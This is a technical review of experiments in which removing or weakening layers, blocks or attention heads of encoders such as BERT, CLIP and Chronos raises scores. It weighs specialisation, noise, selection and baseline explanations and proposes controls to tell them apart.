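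LayerDrop is a form of dropout that skips entire layers at random during training so that users can remove some later. Users can also remove layers from models trained without it. Sajjad and colleagues compared an ordinary RoBERTa cut to six layers with a six-layer version of a model trained with LayerDrop. The ordinary one scored higher on two of three tasks, including entailment (84.44 against 82.90). Both received further training after the cut, which probably hid some of LayerDrop's benefit. Wang and Tu found that even with LayerDrop, some parts of their translation models remained much more important than others.

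## When removing part of an encoder improves its output

Removing part of an encoder sometimes improves its predictions. Training should weaken any part that makes predictions worse on the training task and data, so an improvement there would be surprising. But most reported improvements come from other tasks, or from small tests where a score can rise by luck.

There are four main explanations, and they make different predictions:

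| Explanation | Why the score rises | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Specialisation | The last layers fit the pretraining task at the expense of information that a new task needs | The gain comes from changing the last layers, appears on tasks unlike pretraining, and persists on new datasets |
| Noise | The removed part interferes with the prediction | Removing this part helps more than removing others of the same size, and removing more of it helps more |
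| Selection or chance | Researchers try several removals and keep the best | The gain shrinks or disappears on new tasks, and another removal wins when they repeat the test |
| Baseline | The model used for comparison was already damaged or unusually poor | The gain disappears when they compare with an intact, typical model |

The specialisation and noise explanations can both be right, because information that helps with pretraining may interfere with another task. The baseline explanation may account for the fall in CRPS at block 23 of Chronos-T5-Large, where Mishra's cumulative run didn't start from the intact model's forecast.

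### A gain in Chronos-2 that did not last

Luc and colleagues removed whole blocks from Chronos-2, the encoder-only forecasting model, to reduce its running costs. They ranked its 12 blocks by the cosine similarity between each block's input and output, and removed the blocks that changed their input least, without further training. To decide how many to remove, they tried every number from zero to six on six forecasting tasks and kept the best. Their score compares the model's error with that of a simple forecast that repeats the previous season:

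skill = 100 × (1 − geometric mean of (model's error / simple forecast's error))

A skill of 10% therefore means that the model's error is typically 10% lower than the simple forecast's. Removing only block 6 gave the best result. Luc and colleagues then tested the shortened model on 25 tasks, but these included the six they had used to choose it. The last two rows of the table separate out the other 19 tasks, using the published averages.

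| Tasks | Error measure | Skill of full model | Skill without block 6 | Change in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six used for choosing | MASE (central forecast) | 9.57% | 10.24% | −0.7% |
| Six used for choosing | Weighted quantile loss (whole distribution) | 26.89% | 28.65% | −2.4% |
| All 25 | MASE | 22.99% | 21.87% | +1.5% |
| All 25 | Weighted quantile loss | 41.24% | 41.53% | −0.5% |
| Other 19 | MASE | 26.8% | 25.2% | +2.2% |
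| Other 19 | Weighted quantile loss | 45.2% | 45.1% | +0.1% |

Neither measure improved on the 19 tasks that were not used to make the choice. Luc and colleagues couldn't explain why the probabilistic score rose on the full set while the point-forecast score fell, but the rise comes entirely from the six tasks they used to make it.

Selection can produce this pattern even if removing a block makes no real difference. The measured change is then as likely to be a gain as a loss, and researchers who keep the shortened model only when it scores better will see an improvement every time they keep it. The problem gets worse with more options, and if all seven were equally good, the full model would score best only one time in seven. Fewer options were competitive here, because removing many blocks clearly did harm, but the gain was also small. The point-forecast error fell on four of the six tasks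 and rose on two, and the average improvement of 0.7% has a standard error of about 0.6%.

The other 19 tasks don't show that removing block 6 is generally harmful either. Two of them account for nearly all of the 2.2%. The error rose by 18% on Australian electricity demand, which has only five series, and by 26% on FRED-MD, a collection of economic series. On the remaining 17 tasks the average change was almost exactly zero. Without the largest improvement, an 8% fall in error on COVID deaths, the error on the other 16 rose by an average of 0.6%. Block 6 seems to matter a good deal for a few series but little for most.

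Luc and colleagues also removed block 5 instead of block 6, on the six tasks they had used for choosing. This gave a skill of 9.16% on the central forecast, slightly below the full model, and 28.40% on the whole distribution, almost as high as without block 6. If block 6 had contained something particularly harmful, removing its neighbour shouldn't have produced nearly the same probabilistic gain. It's only one comparison, but it suggests that the gain depended more on those six tasks, or on removing any middle block, than on block 6 itself.

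Removing six blocks lowered skill on the six tasks to −69.9%, making the model's error 1.9 times as large as before. The ranking had selected blocks 1 to 6, so the model lost half its depth in one continuous stretch. When Wiliński and colleagues skipped 13 of the 24 encoder layers in Chronos-T5-Large but kept the first and last layer of every group, the error rose by only 17%. The two models differ in other ways too, but removing blocks from across the network may do less damage than removing consecutive ones. A ranking that scores each block separately doesn't account for this.

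### What the last block of Chronos-2 implies about Chronos-T5

The last block of Chronos-2, block 11, was by far the least redundant by cosine similarity, scoring 0.576 while the other eleven scored between 0.852 and 0.963. A low score alone wouldn't prove that the block matters, so Luc and colleagues removed it to check. Skill on the six tasks fell to −47.30% for the central forecast and −63.09% for the whole distribution, so one error rose by 63% and the other more than doubled.

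This fits the specialisation explanation, which predicts gains only on tasks unlike pretraining. Chronos-2 was both pretrained and tested on forecasting. Its prediction head was trained on the output of block 11, so removing that block gives the head a kind of vector it was never trained on.

The last encoder layer of Chronos-T5-Large is plausibly important too. The decoder's cross-attention also learned to work with that layer's output, so skipping the layer might well do serious damage. But that wouldn't necessarily mean Mishra was wrong to find it less important.

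But Mishra deleted features from the state after that layer rather than skipping the layer, so both results could hold in the same model. Suppose the last layer rotates every vector into the form the decoder expects. Skipping it would ruin the forecast, but deleting a few of the thousands of features in the rotated vectors might hardly matter. The Chronos-2 result shows that a last encoder layer's contribution can be essential, but it is little evidence about the features in that layer's state. The two studies also share no test data, because a loading problem made Luc and colleagues leave out the ETT datasets.

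### Heads and layers in BERT

The best-known early report of improvement concerns attention heads. In *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned a 12-layer BERT on seven language tasks and then disabled its 144 heads one at a time by making each head give every word the same weight, 1/L for a text of L words. This is milder than removal because the head still adds an average over the whole text to the residual stream, though it can no longer concentrate on particular words.

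On every task, disabling some heads raised the score. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on sentence similarity to 1.2 points on recognising paraphrases. Disabling all 12 heads in a layer sometimes helped too. The largest gain was 3.2 points, from disabling the first layer on RTE, a small entailment dataset. On two larger datasets, QNLI and MNLI, disabling that layer lowered the score by up to 0.2 points.

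A search over 144 heads will usually find some that seem harmful. If disabling a head changed the score only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, the best of 144 independent results would be a gain of about one point on average. The 3.2-point gain from disabling a layer on RTE is larger, but it amounts to only nine more correct answers, because RTE has just 277 validation questions. It is also the largest of 84 results, from 12 layers on seven tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues measured the gains on the same validation data they used to identify the heads and layers whose removal helped, and they report no repeats with different random seeds.

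Selection can't explain all of the improvement, though. On RTE and the paraphrase task, disabling a random head also raised the score on average, even though this doesn't involve picking the best head. The heads might be slightly harmful on these two small datasets, perhaps because fine-tuning on so few examples left them attending to the wrong words. Or the fine-tuned model may have scored slightly low on the validation questions by chance, in which case almost any small disturbance would look like an improvement. Fine-tuning several copies of BERT would distinguish these explanations. If the heads are harmful, disabling a random one should raise the average score in most copies rather than only some.

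The gain on RTE came from the first layer, whereas the specialisation explanation predicts that changing the last layers should help most. On six of the seven tasks, attention also changed most in the last two layers during fine-tuning, so those layers had adapted to the new task by the time of the test.

In the same experiments, some heads had a function people can name but didn't seem necessary to the model. Kovaleva and colleagues used 473 annotated sentences to look for heads in the pretrained model that connect a word to the other elements of the situation it describes, such as "agitated" to the person who is agitated. They found two, and disabling either one did not lower the fine-tuned model's accuracy on any task. By contrast, the entailment and sentence-similarity models both relied on the same two heads in layers 2 and 4, which gave high weight to words that appeared in both sentences,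 a function that people can also name and that is useful for comparing sentences.

More recent work tries to improve forecasting models by removing parts of them. According to Luc and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues (2025) prune individual neurons before fine-tuning, on the theory that one forecasting task needs only a fraction of a model's parameters. Because the model is fine-tuned after pruning, a gain doesn't show that the removed neurons were harming the original model.

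### Rewiring the last layer of CLIP

The largest and most reliable improvements come from applying CLIP to semantic segmentation, a task it wasn't trained for. Segmentation requires a label for every part of an image, whereas CLIP learned to match whole images with captions. The simplest way to segment an image with CLIP is to compare the final vector of each image tile with the vectors of class names such as "grass" or "dog".

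Researchers score the result by mean intersection over union (mIoU). For each class, they take the area given that label in both the prediction and the correct answer, divide it by the area given that label in either, and then average over the classes. On the COCO-Stuff dataset, unmodified CLIP scores only 4.4%.

In *ClearCLIP*, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of the errors by separating the residual stream entering the last layer from what the layer's attention adds to it. On COCO-Stuff, the incoming stream alone scored 0.01%, the attention output alone 11.6%, and the sum of the two 4.4%. They therefore dropped the incoming stream from the output. They also dropped the feed-forward part and changed the attention so that each tile gathers information from tiles with similar queries, instead of matching its query against their keys. The table shows the average mIoU on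 five datasets.

| Attention in the last layer | Stream and feed-forward part kept | Both dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.6% | 27.6% |
| Based on similar queries | 27.3% | 37.5% |

With the new attention, dropping only the stream gave 33.7%, while dropping only the feed-forward part gave 25.9%, slightly worse than keeping both. Most of the benefit of dropping both parts therefore comes from dropping the stream.

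These results don't show that CLIP can do without its last layer. *ClearCLIP* does nearly the opposite of layer removal, discarding the incoming stream and keeping the layer's attention output:

output = attention_l(h_(l-1))

The earlier layers still matter, because the last layer's attention computes its output from theirs. But the last layer's attention makes the segmentation usable, and skipping that layer would leave the part that scores 0.01%.

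Lan and colleagues also found out why the stream is such a problem. In CLIP, a few of its coordinates grow very large with depth, and they are largely the same coordinates for every tile. For example, two tiles with vectors (100, 1, 0) and (100, 0, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9999, but without the first coordinate their similarity is 0. The large shared coordinates therefore hide the differences between tiles, as the noise explanation requires.

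The noise explanation also predicts that segmentation should improve gradually as the stream's influence is reduced. Lan and colleagues tested this by multiplying the attention output by increasing factors before adding it to the stream. Larger factors improved segmentation with every type of attention they tried, and a smaller factor made it worse. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance, since they appeared on all five datasets, in two sizes of CLIP, and in OpenCLIP, a version trained on public data. In the larger CLIP, the complete method raised the average from 5.4% to 34.5%.

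#### Where the useful information gets lost

In *TraceCLIP*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026) examined the parts of the last layer in more detail. They used photographs with hand-drawn boxes around objects, averaged the vectors of the tiles inside each box, and checked whether the class name closest to that average was correct.

| Vectors used | Accuracy, smaller CLIP | Accuracy, larger CLIP |
|---|---|---|
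| Stream entering the last layer | 5.2% | 0.9% |
| Attention output | 35.7% | 37.9% |
| Attention output plus stream | 15.1% | 9.9% |
| Feed-forward output | 0.4% | 3.2% |
| Final output | 11.3% | 8.7% |
| Each tile's contribution to the special position | 43.1% | 47.1% |

Accuracy falls by more than half when the network adds the attention output back to the stream. The feed-forward part lowers it relatively little further. When Liu and colleagues replaced the feed-forward output at every tile with the average over all tiles, accuracy did not improve (10.6% and 8.7%), so the variation in that output from tile to tile isn't the main problem.

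The last row comes from the attention that builds the vector for the whole image. This vector receives a weighted sum of information from the tiles, and Liu and colleagues read each tile's term of that sum separately. These terms identify objects about four or five times as accurately as the tiles' own final vectors. This makes sense because CLIP's training matches the whole-image vector with the caption, which rewards tiles for contributing information that corresponds to words. The training objective doesn't use the tiles' own final vectors, so nothing pushes them to match words.

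That supports specialisation as the deeper reason for the noise. Lan and colleagues provide some further evidence from DINO, an image encoder trained without captions, whose stream has no comparable peaks. They attribute the difference to CLIP's training objective, but DINO also learned from different data, so the comparison can't establish the cause. *OV-Stitcher* (2026) compared several versions of CLIP and found that higher accuracy at classifying whole images didn't necessarily come with better segmentation. This also suggests that segmentation requires different things from an encoder than tasks close to its pretraining do.

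The 5.2% for the incoming stream may understate how much information the stream contains about objects, because Liu and colleagues had to pass it through CLIP's final projection, which was trained on the last layer's output. The stream could be semantically rich by another measure, such as a probe trained on the stream itself, and still be harmful when passed directly to the projection.

#### Changes to earlier layers

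Discarding parts of the last layer is now routine in this field. *Looking Beyond the Window* (2026) describes a group of methods that remove the last layer's feed-forward part and residual connection, which they treat as sources of noise. *Sparse Attention for Dense Open-Vocabulary Prediction in CLIP* (2026) uses a last layer without any mixing between tiles as a standard baseline. *Target Refocusing via Attention Redistribution for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation* (2025) criticises this focus on the last layer, because errors about where things are can arise in earlier layers.

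Zhou, Jiang and Zhu (2025), in *Improving Visual Discriminability of CLIP for Training-Free Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, measured at each layer before the last whether tiles from the same class had more similar vectors than tiles from different classes, and how well the tiles matched the correct class names. In the 12-layer version of CLIP, similarity within classes improved at first but dropped sharply in layers 10 and 11. The match with class names kept rising, though only slightly by then. These late layers therefore lose much of the distinction between objects while matching words only slightly better, as the specialisation explanation predicts.

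Zhou and colleagues tried to recover some of that distinction by weakening the late layers without removing them. In layers 10 and 11, they multiplied the stream by 1.1 and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward parts by 0.9. This raised the average mIoU on four benchmarks from 27.5% to 28.1%. The gain fell to 0.2 points when they either included layer 9 or adjusted layers 10 and 11 more strongly. The benefit is small and depends on which layers are weakened and by how much.

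Zhou and colleagues also found a few tiles in the later layers with very large vectors that attract attention from nearly everywhere in the image. Replacing these tiles with an average of their neighbours improved segmentation when done just before the last layer, but worsened it when done at earlier layers. They suggest that the abnormal tiles supply a constant that later layers rely on. A component that the network needs for its intermediate computation can therefore degrade the output if it is still present at the end.

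Zhou and colleagues tuned their settings on images from three dataset collections, but their results suggest that this did not inflate their gains. When they added their complete method to *ClearCLIP*, mIoU rose by an average of 2.4 points on the four benchmarks from those collections and by 5.1 points on three benchmarks from two other collections. A gain that came from tuning should be smaller on the new data, as the gain from pruning Chronos-2 was.

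### Stopping before the last layer

Early exit takes a model's prediction from an intermediate layer and skips the later layers. If that prediction is better than the final layer's, the skipped layers must have made it worse. Intermediate layers of BERT and other encoders often beat the last one on embedding tasks, but these comparisons test each layer's output as input for new tasks. They don't show that the encoder's own prediction would improve if it stopped sooner.

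The clearest figures come from a decoder-only language model. In *The Generalization Ridge*, Chang, Deng and Chen (2025) fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 small on sequences in which a number rises by a fixed step and returns to the start after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. Each number came with a random number that the model had to ignore. The cycle always had 13 values during training, but the test also included other lengths between 5 and 25.

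| Layer that gives the answer | Accuracy, cycle length used in training | Accuracy, other cycle lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.0% | 40.7% |
| 9 | 0.6% | 42.0% |
| 10 | 72.9% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 42.9% |
| 12 | 100.0% | 41.4% |

Compared with using the whole model, stopping at layer 10 raised accuracy by 15.5 points on unfamiliar cycle lengths but lowered it by 27.1 points on the familiar length. Chang and colleagues conclude that middle layers hold more general knowledge and the last layers memorise patterns from training. These results fit the specialisation explanation, since whether the last layers help depends on how closely the test resembles the training.

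Layers 8 and 9 solve about 40% of the problems of unfamiliar length and almost none of those of familiar length, which makes it less clear what the test measures. Learning the general rule should help with both, so part of the accuracy on unfamiliar lengths may come from a shortcut that works on some of them. The same shortcut might account for some of the 56.9% at layer 10.

In a second experiment, Chang and colleagues let the model choose how much to rely on each layer. They froze all its weights and gave every layer a single adjustable number, β_l:

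h_l = h_(l-1) + β_l f_l(h_(l-1))

A β of 1 leaves the layer unchanged, and a β of 0 removes it. The β values were fitted once on familiar data and once on data that differed systematically from the training data (a distribution shift). Over five runs, the fit on shifted data gave the final layers less weight. The same happened on a second task, reasoning about family relationships.

This is better evidence than a single early exit, because the later layers stay in place and the fit can strengthen or weaken each one. But Chang and colleagues fitted the numbers on the shifted data itself, so the experiment shows what would have helped there, not that anyone could have known in advance which layers to weaken. The evidence also comes from decoders. Something similar may well happen in encoders with a prediction head, but there is less reason to expect it in an encoder that feeds a decoder, like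 that of Chronos-T5.

### Controls that separate the explanations

An experimenter can use held-out tasks to check whether an improvement comes from selection. The experimenter splits the tasks into two groups before starting, uses one group to choose what to remove, and reports the result only on the other. If the reported score covers all the tasks, as in the Chronos-2 study, it partly reflects any luck in that choice. Repeating the procedure with many different splits helps, because the result can depend on which group contains one or two unusual tasks.

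The number of tasks also limits what such a test can detect. Across the 19 tasks that Luc and colleagues didn't use for choosing, the change in point-forecast error had a standard deviation of about 7%. With that much variation, it would take roughly 400 tasks to distinguish a true average improvement of 0.7% from zero.

Matched random removals test whether a gain depends on the particular part removed. Chronos-2 has only 12 blocks, so an experimenter testing the removal of one block can compare it with removing each of the others. There are 924 ways to remove six blocks, so the experimenter would use a random sample of perhaps 100. When the part removed is a single feature, the random features used for comparison should fire about as often and have vectors of similar length. If random removals help just as much, the gain doesn't come from filtering out a specific kind of noise, even if it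 persists on new tasks. Kovaleva and colleagues' average over all heads is a simple version of this control, and it showed that removing a randomly chosen head was enough to produce a gain on two tasks.

Training a model several times with different random seeds shows whether a gain comes from the model's design or from one trained copy. For BERT, this would mean fine-tuning perhaps 20 copies on RTE and disabling the first layer in each. An average gain of 3 points across the 20 copies would be more convincing than a gain in a single copy when the average is zero. Running Chronos-2 again doesn't help, because it always produces the same forecast from the same history. It can be tested on other stretches of the same series, since Luc and colleagues used only one per series, but a proper repeat would require pretraining the model again.

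None of these controls detects a bad baseline. If the reference model is damaged, removing a part can look helpful on held-out tasks and with every seed. The experimenter therefore also has to run the intact model on the same data and, in an autoencoder experiment, the full reconstruction.
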